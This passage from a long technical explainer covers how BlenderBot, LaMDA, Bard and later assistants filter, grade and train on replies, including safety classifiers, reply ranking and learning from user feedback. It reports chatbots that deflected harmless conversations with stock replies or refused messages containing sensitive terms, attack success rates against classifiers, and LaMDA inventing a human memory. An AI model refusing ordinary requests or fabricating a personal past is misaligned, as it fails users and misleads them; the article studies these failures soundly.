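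The researchers called a conversation adversarial if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter of the conversations were adversarial. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in these conversations and 0.59% in the rest. In the adversarial conversations, 23% of the messages written by people were inappropriate.

The filter's F1 was 80.5 on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue but only 51.4 on the public conversations. The lower score understates its performance, because the filter had already blocked the unsafe replies it could detect, leaving only those it had missed in the data. Retraining it with labels from the public conversations raised its F1 on them to 98.4. Its scores on most older tests changed little, but its score on one set of messages written to fool classifiers fell from 86.2 to 78.7.

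The researchers also tested baked-in safety again, on a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 model. Without this training, 64.2% of its replies in the most hostile public conversations were safe. Training it to give a single stock reply raised that to 99.4%, but the model then gave that reply almost everywhere, which ruined ordinary conversation. The share of its replies that a separate model predicted people would like fell from 83.3% to 39.7%.

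The researchers fixed this in two ways. They varied the wording of these replies and mentioned the subject that had caused the problem. They also used examples of unnecessary caution to train the model not to give these replies in harmless conversations, whereas the first baked-in models had used labels for unsafe replies to learn when to change the subject. Safety stayed at 99.6%, and predicted approval rose to 90.4%. The training also included a method for learning from good and bad replies, which is why predicted approval exceeded the original 83.3%.

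### Output classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Developers of later assistants have kept the two-stage design, often for a narrower range of much more serious harms. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that checks what the user writes and another that checks the answer as the model produces it, so the software can stop the answer partway through. Language models generated the training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so people had to write fewer of them. In Anthropic's automated test, the classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

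OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-level check for biological risks. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks the answers in those conversations for dangerous information. Meta distributes a classifier, Llama Guard 4, for other developers to use. Its model card (2025) says that the classifier can check both requests and answers, and that it identifies the kind of harm in messages it labels unsafe. Developers can therefore treat bad medical advice differently from hate speech, which BlenderBot's safe-or-unsafe classifier did not allow.

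Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, as the classifier trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue did. To save computing power, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more computationally intensive classifier. Anthropic reports that the system refused 0.05% of real traffic.

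## How LaMDA was trained to grade, filter and rank its own replies

Google used a single network both to write LaMDA's replies and to check them, whereas Meta's safety filter for BlenderBot was a separate network, much smaller than the chatbot. LaMDA writes several replies to each message, predicts how crowdworkers would rate them, and sends the one with the best predicted ratings.

### One network for writing and grading

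A language model can grade a reply by predicting the grade as text. Thoppilan and colleagues turned each label into a short sequence containing the context, a marker showing where the reply starts, the reply, the name of an attribute, and the rating. In one of their examples, the context is "What's up?", the reply is "not much", the attribute is "sensible", and the rating is 1. Two more examples use the same exchange with the attributes "interesting" and "unsafe", both rated 0.

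LaMDA learns from these sequences by next-token prediction, but only the rating counts towards the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log P(rating | context, reply, attribute name)

The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives the correct rating a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if that probability is 0.1.

Leaving the reply out of the loss matters because many of the rated replies are bad. Crowdworkers had provoked thousands of unsafe ones, and ordinary next-token training on those conversations would have taught LaMDA to write more of them. When only the rating counts towards the loss, the model can learn that a slur is unsafe without learning to produce it. Google also trained LaMDA to write replies, using examples that contain no rating and in which only the reply counts towards the loss.

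To grade a new reply, the software adds an attribute name to it and reads the probability that the model assigns to the desired rating, such as a 0 for "unsafe". This gives a score between 0 and 1, whereas every training label was either 0 or 1. The score can reflect some of the disagreement among raters that was lost in the majority vote. If a kind of reply divides raters, some examples will be labeled 1 and others 0, so the model's best prediction for a new one is in between. But a middling score can also mean that the model has seen too few similar replies to judge.

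Grading this way takes little extra computation, because a Transformer can keep its intermediate results for text it has already processed, and the writing and grading examples have the same layout up to the end of the reply. If the context has 100 tokens and the reply has 20, a separate classifier would have to process all 120. LaMDA has already processed them, so each question adds only a few tokens. If the attribute name and the rating are one token each, all four questions would add about eight tokens.

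Fine-tuning also took little computing time. The initial training of the largest model took 57.7 days on 1,024 of Google's AI chips, or about 1.4 million chip-hours. Fine-tuning it took 36 hours on 64 chips, or 2,304 chip-hours, less than 0.2% as much. The initial training of the smallest LaMDA model, with 2 billion parameters, also took 2,304 chip-hours.

Because the same network writes and grades replies, it may miss its own errors when grading. In one published conversation, LaMDA correctly told a user that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, then added that he had brought back rock samples from there. A network that generates such a claim may also give it a high score. The paper doesn't test for this. It also gives no accuracy figures for the classifiers, whereas Meta published F1 scores for its safety filters.

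### Choosing a reply

When a user sends a message, the software first samples several candidate replies. The untuned version of LaMDA sampled 16, drawing each token from the 40 most likely, and the paper doesn't give a different number for the fine-tuned version. The software then drops every candidate whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, which Google has not published. It ranks the rest by a weighted sum and sends the winner:

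score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The highest possible score is 5. Here is an invented example, in which a user says they have just come back from a week of hiking in Norway:

| Candidate reply | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Safety check | Score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "That sounds great!" | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Pass | 3.06 | 1.12 |
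| B: "Lovely! Did you get to see any of the fjords?" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Pass | 3.95 | 2.05 |
| C: "The fjords taught me to hike, and they were strict teachers." | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Pass | 3.40 | 2.20 |
| D: "Next time, double the painkillers and march all night like a Viking." | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Fail | (4.26) | (2.42) |

Reply D would have the highest score, but the software has already dropped it for its dangerous medical advice. The separate safety threshold keeps a dangerous reply from being chosen for its wit, which could happen if safety were just another term in the sum.

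Of the remaining three, LaMDA would send B. With equal weights it would send C, which is more striking but has a good chance of making no sense. Because sensibleness has triple weight, a reply that loses 0.1 on it must gain a combined 0.3 on the other two attributes to make up the difference.

The way Google labelled its data also favours sensible replies. A reply could be labelled "specific" only if most raters had called it sensible, and "interesting" only if most had called it specific. If the classifier's probabilities matched these labels perfectly, C could score no higher than 0.60 on any attribute, and B would win even with equal weights, by 2.05 to 1.80. But LaMDA predicts each attribute separately, so the three predictions can be inconsistent. Extra weight on sensibleness gives some protection when that happens. Thoppilan and colleagues say only that the 3:1:1 weighting worked well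 for all their measures, and they don't report results for other weightings.

Developers can change these rules without retraining the network. The researchers suggest using different safety thresholds for different applications, depending on the risks and benefits of each. When they set LaMDA up to recommend music, they also ranked replies containing YouTube links higher.

The LaMDA paper doesn't explain what the system sends if every candidate reply fails the safety check. Meta prepared a change of subject for that situation.

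### Fine-tuning on dialogue that passed the classifiers

Google also used the classifiers to score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from LaMDA's initial training data. It kept the 800,000 turns they rated as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, then fine-tuned LaMDA to write each one when given the dialogue that came before it.

People had written this dialogue, mostly on public forums, and LaMDA had probably seen much of it already. The fine-tuning therefore added little or no new text, but it trained the model to imitate only the best third of these turns.

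Crowdworkers had rated the quality of about 110,000 replies, by the lower of the two published totals. Classifiers trained on those ratings then scored 2.5 million turns that no crowdworker had rated, for a tiny fraction of what it would have cost to hire people to do it.

Cheng and Thoppilan explain that the aim was to increase the "density" of good candidates. A model that writes good replies more often gives the classifiers more good replies to choose from, so the two uses of the ratings should help each other.

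In *Notes on Google's LaMDA paper*, the AI researcher Owain Evans compares the classifiers to a reward model. He contrasts LaMDA with WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. Both systems appear to have picked the best of several replies, but only LaMDA's developers also used the scores to choose text for fine-tuning.

When Meta cleaned its Reddit data in a similar way, it lost the examples of people responding to abuse. LaMDA's classifiers have an advantage in principle because they rate each reply in context, so a calm answer to an insult could pass. The LaMDA paper doesn't report how many such exchanges remained among the 800,000 turns.

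The classifiers could also misjudge this text, because they were trained on LaMDA's replies to crowdworkers, and strangers on a forum write differently. They might misclassify slang or an in-joke that was rare in the rated conversations, for example. Google doesn't report asking people to check a sample of what the classifiers kept and rejected, or say how high a turn had to score to be kept.

### What the fine-tuning gained

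Thoppilan and colleagues call the first stage of fine-tuning "quality-safety". It includes training the classifiers, using them to filter and rank replies, and fine-tuning on the 800,000 selected turns. A second stage taught LaMDA to look up facts. The table shows the percentage of replies that crowdworkers gave each label:

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
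| 2 billion parameters, untuned | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 |
| 8 billion, untuned | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 87.5 |
| 137 billion, untuned | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 |
| 137 billion, after quality-safety fine-tuning | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 |
| 2 billion, after both stages | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 |
| 8 billion, after both stages | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 93.5 |
| 137 billion, after both stages | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 |

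For the largest model, the first stage cut the share of replies that counted as not sensible from 19.8% to 7.2%, and the share that counted as unsafe from 12% to 5.4%. The safety test used contexts in which people were trying to provoke the chatbot, so the unsafe shares are probably higher than they would be in ordinary conversation.

After fine-tuning, SSI, the average of the three quality scores, rose from 48.6% to 64.4%. Specificity improved most, by 27 points, while interestingness rose by only about 7. A reply had to count as specific before it could count as interesting. If Google applied that rule in testing as it did in training, about 32% of the model's specific replies were interesting before fine-tuning (15.8 out of 49.8), compared with 30% afterward (23.2 out of 77.1). The gain in interestingness would then come mainly from the model writing more specific replies.

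In the smallest model, fine-tuning did raise the same share, from 23% to 31%, roughly the level that the largest model had reached without fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning, the model with 2 billion parameters gave safe replies 93.8% of the time, compared with 88% for an untuned model nearly 70 times its size. Each score comes from 1,458 test contexts, so chance could easily move it by about a point, but not by nearly six. The small model had gone through both stages of fine-tuning, but the fact-checking stage probably doesn't explain much of the difference, since it raised the largest model's safety by only 0.6 points.

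Once Google had fine-tuned the models, size made little difference to safety. The 137-billion-parameter model scored 1.4 points higher than the 2-billion-parameter model, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the 2-billion one. "LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" says that scaling combined with safety fine-tuning significantly improves safety, but most of that improvement seems to come from the fine-tuning.

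Sensibleness, by contrast, rose by 5 points in the smallest model and 12 in the largest after fine-tuning, so the tuned small model ended up only slightly ahead of the untuned large one. A small network may be able to recognise a slur but not follow a conversation well enough to notice a contradiction. The results also fit another explanation, which is that a larger model starts with more sensible candidates to choose from.

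For sensibleness, the scores don't support Evans's guess that, on a naive extrapolation, making the model somewhat larger would bring the same improvements. Between 2 billion and 137 billion parameters, the untuned models gained 3.6 points, or about 2 points for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 92.8% would take a model more than a million times larger than the largest LaMDA. For interestingness, the same calculation gives a model about 500 times larger. Three models are far too few for a reliable forecast, but their scores fit the researchers' view that human ratings brought improvements that size alone could not bring in practice.

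### What the replies looked like

The researchers published some answers that the untuned and fine-tuned models gave to the same questions. When a user asked how to get rid of homeless people, the untuned model answered, "Send them off to war!" The fine-tuned model replied that you can't just get rid of them, that there will always be people with bad luck or mental illness, and that the user could offer to help. When asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the untuned model suggested uranium, while the fine-tuned model told the user to see a doctor.

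Fine-tuning did not improve every answer. When a user said they were depressed and asked what to do, the untuned model suggested taking a walk, calling a friend and, if those didn't help, seeing a psychiatrist. The fine-tuned model replied that it watched stand-up comedy on Netflix, which makes you laugh and forget about it. The researchers chose these examples by hand and acknowledge that some of LaMDA's answers remained problematic.

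The second question about oils came from a set of prompts that OpenAI researchers had written to expose weaknesses in language models. On those prompts, an automatic toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.14. That is a smaller relative improvement than in Google's safety test, where the share of replies that crowdworkers rated unsafe fell by more than half. The two tests used different questions and measures, so this may not mean that LaMDA did worse on unfamiliar prompts. But Google's test conversations came from the same collection as LaMDA's training data, and the raters applied the same rules it was trained on, which would favour LaMDA.

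Google also had crowdworkers talk to LaMDA in two roles it hadn't been specifically fine-tuned for, and other crowdworkers judged the replies. As Mount Everest, the fine-tuned model gave helpful replies 65% of the time, compared with 18% for the untuned model. For the music recommender role, the rates were 57% and 31%. A helpful reply had to contain correct information, so the training in looking up facts probably contributed to the improvement. Both versions stayed in character 84% to 91% of the time, so LaMDA had already learned to play a role through imitation, before fine-tuning.

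### Selection or fine-tuning?

Google's results don't show how much of the gain came from training the model to write better replies and how much from using classifiers to choose among them, because the first row after the untuned models includes both. Separating the two effects would take two more tests, one of the fine-tuned model without the classifiers choosing its replies and one of the untuned model with them choosing.

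The LaMDA paper's abstract attributes the improvement in safety to filtering. This is plausible because when Meta used the same classifier for filtering and for training on BlenderBot, filtering finished replies worked better than training the chatbot to avoid unsafe ones. But Meta trained BlenderBot to change the subject, whereas Google trained LaMDA on selected dialogue, so filtering may not have been the more effective method for LaMDA.

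Without a comparison of the gains from fine-tuning and selection, developers can't tell whether LaMDA needs to write and grade many candidates for every message. If most of the gain came from fine-tuning, they could send the first reply the model wrote and use much less computation. If most came from selection, skipping that step would lose most of the gain, and anyone who obtained the model without the selection software would get a less safe chatbot.

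The untuned baseline also makes the results harder to interpret, because it already chose among replies. Like Meena, it sampled several and sent the one with the best score based on probability and length. Google therefore compared an untuned model that chose by its own probabilities with a fine-tuned one that chose by predicted ratings. Choosing the likeliest of 20 replies had raised Meena's SSA by about ten points over a single random sample. If it helped LaMDA similarly, the full gain in quality over the model's raw output was larger than the results suggest. Meena's gain is no guide to the effect on safety, since the likeliest reply to a provocation may be no safer than the others.

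Comparisons between LaMDA and people also need caution. LaMDA beat crowdworkers on interestingness, but only 25.7% of its replies earned the "interesting" label, and the crowdworkers had little training and no extra pay for being interesting. These results are weak support for Evans's conclusion that LaMDA was "superhumanly interesting". LaMDA was also well behind the crowdworkers on safety, even though they were a weak standard.

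### Faults that grading one reply misses

Some faults appear only across several replies. Thoppilan and colleagues found that LaMDA could keep promising to answer a question later without ever doing so. A single promise makes sense and may be specific to the question, but repeating it is a fault. The quality test was poorly suited to catching this because its contexts had at most three turns. LaMDA also sometimes tried to end conversations too early or invented details about the user.

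Bias can escape the classifiers in the same way. The paper gives the example of a model that rarely refers to women as chief executives when discussing management. Each reply that mentions a male executive is unobjectionable, so a filter that checks replies one at a time would let them all through. Detecting the pattern would require counting across many conversations.

The classifiers were also limited to the qualities Google had chosen to measure. When a user asked whether LaMDA had ever bullied anyone, the fine-tuned model described an invented memory of insulting a girl's hair in first grade and apologised to her by name. The reply would be sensible if a person wrote it, and it is specific and rather interesting, but none of the four classifiers was trained to check whether a chatbot was claiming a human past. Google's fact-checking rules also exempted statements like "I baked three cakes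 last week" from needing a source, because they belonged to a character the model was improvising.

### Learning from rewritten replies

For factual accuracy, Google relied mainly on corrections instead of ratings. It measured groundedness, the percentage of replies with claims about the outside world in which a known source supports those claims. In 4,000 conversations, crowdworkers looked for claims that needed checking, wrote search queries, and rewrote LaMDA's replies to match what they found. LaMDA learned to imitate each step. For example, if its draft says that Rafael Nadal is 31, it sends a query about his age to a search system, a calculator and a translator. When the answer comes back as 35, it either corrects the draft or sends another query, up to a limit that was four in one published example. Google also trained the model to rank its options, using a further 9,000 turns labeled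 for whether a query or correction was right. Groundedness in the largest model rose from 57.9% to 67.9% after the quality-safety stage and to 73.2% after this one. The first stage brought the larger gain even though it hadn't taught LaMDA to search. Part of the reason may be that raters were told to mark factually wrong replies as not sensible. Sources can be wrong, and LaMDA could still misreport them, but users can check claims that come with links.

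### AI Test Kitchen, Bard and Gemini

The public first tried LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen, an app with a few restricted demonstrations. Google opened registration in August 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient* (2022). The engineer in the headline had worked at Google and believed that LaMDA was sentient.

When the app reached New Zealand that October, Google (2022) described three demonstrations. LaMDA described an imaginary place in the first, broke a goal into smaller tasks in the second, and talked about dogs in the third, where it was meant to stay on that subject whatever the user said. Google had also added filters for words and phrases that broke its policies, so it wasn't relying only on LaMDA's own safety scores.

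Specialists had also deliberately tried to make the system fail, and they found subtler problems than before. LaMDA still produced stereotypes about gender and culture, and it sometimes failed to answer messages containing certain terms because it had trouble telling harmless uses from hostile ones. Google doesn't say which part of the system caused this, but a safety filter that reacts to sensitive words regardless of meaning would have the same effect.

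Users could mark each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and Google planned to use these ratings to improve later products. Like the crowdworkers' labels, the ratings judged each reply on its own. The users had chosen to try the app and could decide what to talk about within each demonstration, whereas the crowdworkers had followed written instructions.

Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, announced Bard, a much more ambitious use of LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. Bard was a general conversational service, initially for a group of testers, and it opened to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, describe its model as a "lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA". They don't give its size or say whether it used the ranking formula from the 2022 paper.

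Bard often showed users several drafts of a reply and let them pick one, so users did part of the selection that LaMDA's classifiers had done alone. Picking a draft also provides a comparison between replies, a kind of information that labels on single replies don't provide.

Bard still made factual mistakes. In Google's own demonstration, it got the scientific name of a common houseplant wrong. Google limited the number of exchanges in a conversation to help keep Bard on topic.

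Bard used LaMDA only briefly. In May 2023 Google replaced LaMDA with PaLM 2, which Google's *Bard’s latest update* calls a far more capable language model. Bard later became Gemini.

Google continued to use LaMDA's procedure for choosing a reply after it had moved on to a newer model. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, describes a system that drafts several versions of a reply, checks each for safety, ranks the rest by quality, and shows the user the best. LaMDA used the same steps in the same order, but its training was different. Gemini learned from a reward model that Google had trained on people's comparisons of replies.

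LaMDA's classifiers selected fine-tuning text from dialogue that people had written. Evans suggested going further and having the model produce its own training data. The model would write many answers with the help of search, keep the best and learn from them, and the improved model would then repeat the process. This is a form of expert iteration, in which a slow but careful procedure produces examples that are used to train a faster one.

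Evans saw LaMDA's weak groundedness as an obstacle. A model that can't reliably identify which of its answers are true may select confident mistakes and then learn to make more of them. For Gemini, according to Google, human experts typically wrote the fine-tuning examples or reviewed ones that a model had generated.

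## Learning from good-or-bad feedback in BlenderBot 3

For BlenderBot 3, Meta collected ratings from the people talking to the chatbot, whereas Google had used separate raters for LaMDA. Meta asked users whether each reply was satisfactory and what would have been better, then compared several ways of training on their feedback.

### The FITS experiment

In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) began by asking 152 crowdworkers what they would want from a chatbot that could search the internet. The crowdworkers named topics, tasks related to them, and ways to tell whether the chatbot had completed each task. Their answers produced 1,108 kinds of task, such as finding healthy recipes and choosing gravel for a driveway.

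Crowdworkers then chose one of two random tasks and worked on it with a chatbot. They marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If it wasn't, they described the problem in their own words, picked a cause and supplied a correction:

- If the chatbot had searched for the wrong thing, they wrote a better search query.
- If it had overlooked something useful in the search results, they selected the relevant passage.
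- If the problem was anything else, they wrote a better reply.

The chatbot then received the new query or passage for its next turn, or the software treated the rewritten reply as the chatbot's own, and the conversation continued. Without this help, a weak chatbot could have got stuck at the start of a task, leaving the researchers with no feedback on the later steps. Other crowdworkers judged that 90.4% of the conversations completed the task, but the chatbots couldn't have done this well without the corrections.

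The resulting dataset, FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), contains over 210,000 messages in more than 14,000 conversations. Half of the messages are chatbot replies, so people rated about 105,000 replies. They were satisfied with 57% and blamed the search query for 12%, the use of the search results for 16%, and something else for 15%.

### Six ways to use the feedback

The researchers tried to improve two chatbots of about 3 billion parameters, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, another Meta system. Both search the internet. SeeKeR first writes out the relevant information from the search results and then uses it to write a reply. BlenderBot 2 goes straight from the results to the reply. They compared six methods:

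- fine-tuning the chatbot on the replies that people had rewritten
- fine-tuning its separate steps, or modules, on people's search queries and selected passages
- fine-tuning it to predict people's comments about what was wrong, with special markers to distinguish these from replies
- reranking its candidate replies with a classifier of 311 million parameters, trained on the satisfactory-or-not labels
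- using the same classifier to pick the best of several candidates for each training context, then fine-tuning the chatbot on the winners
- Director, which predicts whether a reply will be good while the chatbot is still writing it

Xu and her co-authors compare fine-tuning on the winning responses to LaMDA's method, although these chatbots learned from their own output, whereas LaMDA learned from dialogue written by people.

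### How Director works

Reranking begins only after the model has written complete replies. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) had recently introduced a method, also called Director, that influences the choice of every token.

The network has two output layers, or heads. The language-model head gives each token its usual probability of coming next. The classifier head estimates, for each possible next token, the probability that the text would count as good with that token added. Director combines them:

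P(token) = (1/Z) × P_LM(token) × P_good(token)^γ

Z scales the results so they add up to 1, and γ controls the classifier's influence. At γ = 0 the model behaves like an ordinary language model. At γ = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, so the probability of a token, given that the text is good, is proportional to its ordinary probability times the probability that the text is good with that token in it.

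Suppose a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas, and the reply so far is "You could try the". The language-model head gives "chicken" a probability of 0.6, "lentil" 0.3 and "soup" 0.1. The classifier head gives them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. With γ = 1, the products are 0.12, 0.27 and 0.05. Scaled to sum to 1, they give "lentil" a 61% chance and "chicken" 27%. A reranker could avoid chicken only if at least one of its finished candidates didn't suggest it.

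The two heads share the rest of the network and train together:

loss = loss_LM + γ × loss_class

Good replies train both heads, while bad replies train only the classifier head, so the model, like LaMDA, doesn't learn to write them. People label whole replies, so every word of a bad reply counts as bad, including harmless ones. This weakness should matter less with enough examples, because harmless words also appear in good replies.

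Director is fast because the classifier head scores the whole vocabulary at once. An earlier method called FUDGE used a separate classifier to check the most likely tokens at every step. In one test, FUDGE took about 2 seconds per reply, compared with 0.32 for Director and 0.23 for the plain model.

Arora and her co-authors tested Director on a small BlenderBot model that had to answer toxic comments. An automatic classifier judged 61% of the plain model's replies safe, compared with 75% with reranking and 90% with Director. People judged 150 replies from each model and found 54 (36%) of the plain model's safe and 107 (71%) of Director's. The classifier had overestimated the safety of both, but Director's advantage was about as large in the human judgments.

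### Results

Crowdworkers tested the methods on the FITS tasks by talking to each version of the chatbots. The table shows the share of replies they found good and the average rating out of five they gave at the end of a conversation.

| Training method | BlenderBot 2: good replies | BlenderBot 2: rating | SeeKeR: good replies | SeeKeR: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 3.09 | 49.3% | 3.52 |
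| Comments in people's own words | 37.0% | 3.22 | 51.3% | 3.55 |
| Rewritten replies | 40.3% | 3.37 | 52.2% | 3.47 |
| Module corrections | 42.0% | 3.35 | 56.7% | 3.64 |
| Reranking (labels only) | 36.1% | 3.00 | 53.7% | 3.55 |
| Fine-tuning on top-ranked candidates (labels only) | 36.4% | 2.83 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Director (labels only) | 37.8% | 3.07 | 55.5% | 3.48 |
| Director with labels and module corrections | 47.0% | 3.38 | 59.1% | 3.73 |

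Every method increased the share of good replies, but the final ratings improved less consistently. None of the three methods that used only good-or-bad labels raised BlenderBot 2's rating, and fine-tuning on top-ranked candidates lowered it from 3.09 to 2.83. For SeeKeR, reranking and Director with only these labels barely changed the rating. The paper doesn't explain why the two measures differed. Perhaps people found more of the replies acceptable without getting any further with their task.

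Director produced more good replies than reranking did, by 1.7 percentage points for BlenderBot 2 and 1.8 for SeeKeR. Xu and colleagues think this is because reranking can succeed only if the model happens to generate a good candidate, while Director can guide the model towards one.

Unlike reranking, Director also retrains the network that writes the replies, which may explain some of its advantage. In Arora and colleagues' safety test, the full Director produced safe replies 90% of the time, but a version with the language model frozen managed only 78%, close to reranking's 75%. In a similar test for contradictions, freezing the language model made almost no difference (91% against 92%), and both versions beat reranking's 87%. Guiding each token was apparently enough to reduce contradictions, but making replies safer also required retraining the network.

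Corrections to individual modules helped more than good-or-bad labels because they show the model what to do differently. A "bad" label on a reply about hotels in Nassau doesn't indicate whether the chatbot searched for the wrong thing, misread the results or wrote a clumsy answer. A corrected search query shows that the search was at fault and gives the model an example to copy.

The types of error support this explanation. Before training, people blamed SeeKeR's search query for 11.9% of its replies. Module corrections reduced this to 8.6%, Director with labels only reduced it to 10.9%, and reranking reduced it to 11.7%. A reranker chooses between replies after the search is over, so it can't fix a bad query.

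Correcting a particular step works best if the chatbot performs that step separately. In SeeKeR, which writes out the relevant information before replying, such corrections reduced errors in using search results from 12.5% to 10.5%. In BlenderBot 2, which has no separate step for this, those errors rose from 18.6% to 20.8%.

Labels are quick to give. The first round of training data had 38,523 labeled replies but only 6,601 rewritten ones. Director using only labels did better than fine-tuning on the rewritten replies with SeeKeR, but worse with BlenderBot 2. Combining labels with module corrections worked best for both models.

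The researchers also retrained the best SeeKeR version on a second round of feedback. On unfamiliar tasks, a measure of how many words its replies shared with reference answers rose from 20.9 to 21.5. The gain is small, the measure is crude, and the researchers didn't have people test this version.

### What BlenderBot 3 learned from the experiment

Crowdworkers also tested BlenderBot 3 on the FITS tasks, along with the first BlenderBot and OPT-175B, the general language model from which Meta built the largest BlenderBot 3:

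| Model | Good replies | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| First BlenderBot (2.7 billion parameters, no internet search) | 24.8% | 2.63 |
| OPT-175B, without examples | 31.0% | 2.67 |
| OPT-175B, with five examples in its input | 43.0% | 3.19 |
| BlenderBot 3 (175 billion parameters) | 64.8% | 4.08 |

BlenderBot 3 learned from the module corrections, even though people wrote them for much smaller chatbots. This suggests that developers can reuse corrections with a larger model, which is harder with labels that describe an old model's mistakes. However, BlenderBot 3 also trained on many other conversations, so the corrections don't account for the whole improvement over OPT-175B.

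Shuster and colleagues hadn't yet added Director when they released BlenderBot 3. Its score is therefore evidence for corrections rather than for Director.

The improvement was also smaller in ordinary conversation than on FITS tasks. When crowdworkers chatted with the systems, they marked 46% of BlenderBot 3's replies as knowledgeable, compared with 15% for the first BlenderBot. But they found only 88% of its replies engaging, compared with 94% for the older system, and they gave BlenderBot 3 a final rating of 4.45, close to the first BlenderBot's 4.32.

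### Hostile teachers

Crowdworkers are paid to give honest feedback, but members of the public can mislabel replies for fun. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated such mislabelling with messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe. They assigned about ten messages to each simulated user. Half the users were "helpers" who gave correct labels, and half were "trolls" who reversed 80% of theirs, so about 40% of all labels were wrong.

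A classifier trained only on helpers' labels had an error rate of 4%, where guessing would give 50%. With the trolls included, the error rate was 31%. Removing all the trolls' data reduced it to 8%, still above 4% because there was less data left. But a real developer wouldn't know which users were trolls.

The best practical method reached 12%. It splits the data into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and uses that classifier to predict the labels in the remaining part. After repeating this for every part, it compares the predictions with each user's labels. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, it discards everything from that user. For the remaining users, it discards only the labels that disagree.

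Judging each label without considering who gave it reached only 19%. One odd label could be a mistake or a reasonable difference of opinion, but eight odd labels out of ten from the same person are more suspicious.

This method fails against what the researchers call gaslight trolls, who write subtly offensive messages and label them all safe. Against them, the method increased the error rate from 21% to 28%. The researchers suspect that the classifier had no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so it couldn't detect the trolls' false labels.

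The simulation used only about 200 training messages and an unusually high proportion of trolls, so its error rates don't predict what would happen to a real chatbot. A method like this could also discard honest users with unusual views, since it treats frequent disagreement as a sign of bad faith.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Public users of BlenderBot 3 could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon beside each message. After a thumbs-down, they could choose a reason, such as "off topic", and the chatbot apologised. It might then ask what it should have said.

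In their 2023 study of these public conversations, Xu and colleagues found that 31% of users gave some feedback, but they reacted to fewer than 5% of the chatbot's messages. Crowdworkers then judged a sample of the messages independently:

| User's reaction | Share of messages crowdworkers found good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down: other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 53.2% |
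| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 38.4% |

A thumbs-up therefore provides little information, because crowdworkers also liked most messages that got no reaction. A thumbs-down is more informative, but crowdworkers still approved of roughly half the messages that users disliked. The users weren't necessarily wrong, since they knew what they had wanted from the conversation. In an earlier check by Shuster and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed with 79% of dislikes, but a message counted as disliked if even one of three crowdworkers disliked it, which made agreement more likely.

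The researchers used these reactions to train classifiers that predict whether a message is good. A classifier trained on users' reactions was right 80.7% of the time. Filtering out unreliable users raised this to 82.0%. A classifier trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8%, with only about 23,000 labels compared with 94,000 user reactions. Combining the crowdworkers' labels with the filtered reactions gave 89.2%.

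This comparison favours crowdworkers, because crowdworkers also supplied the test labels. It shows that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings predict crowdworkers' opinions poorly, but it doesn't show whether they predict what users want.

The researchers trained the chatbot with a technique called Cringe loss. The model learns to imitate good replies as usual. For each token in a bad reply, training samples another token to which the model assigns a high probability, then raises that token's probability relative to the original. Unlike Director, Cringe loss requires no extra output layer.

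The researchers first tried several kinds of training data on a BlenderBot 3 model with 3 billion parameters and used their best classifier to estimate the share of good replies. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised this share only from 83.3% to 85.1%, but using a classifier trained on those ratings to label all the chatbot's messages raised it to 89.5%. The classifier could label the roughly 95% of messages that users hadn't rated and correct some of the users' mistaken ratings.

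Training on the best classifier's labels gave 90.4%, and a second round on the improved model's own replies gave 94.5%. Both scores are probably too high because the same classifier produced the training labels and evaluated the results.

The researchers then trained the full-size model in three rounds to produce BlenderBot 3x. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original model. Among public users, thumbs-up reactions rose from 2.12% to 3.47% of messages, and thumbs-down reactions fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. The public results matter because crowdworkers had also supplied many of the training labels, so the model might have learned their particular tastes. However, users marked slightly more of the new model's replies as nonsensical (0.52%, compared with 0.38%), while crowdworkers marked fewer.

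### Feedback from what users do next

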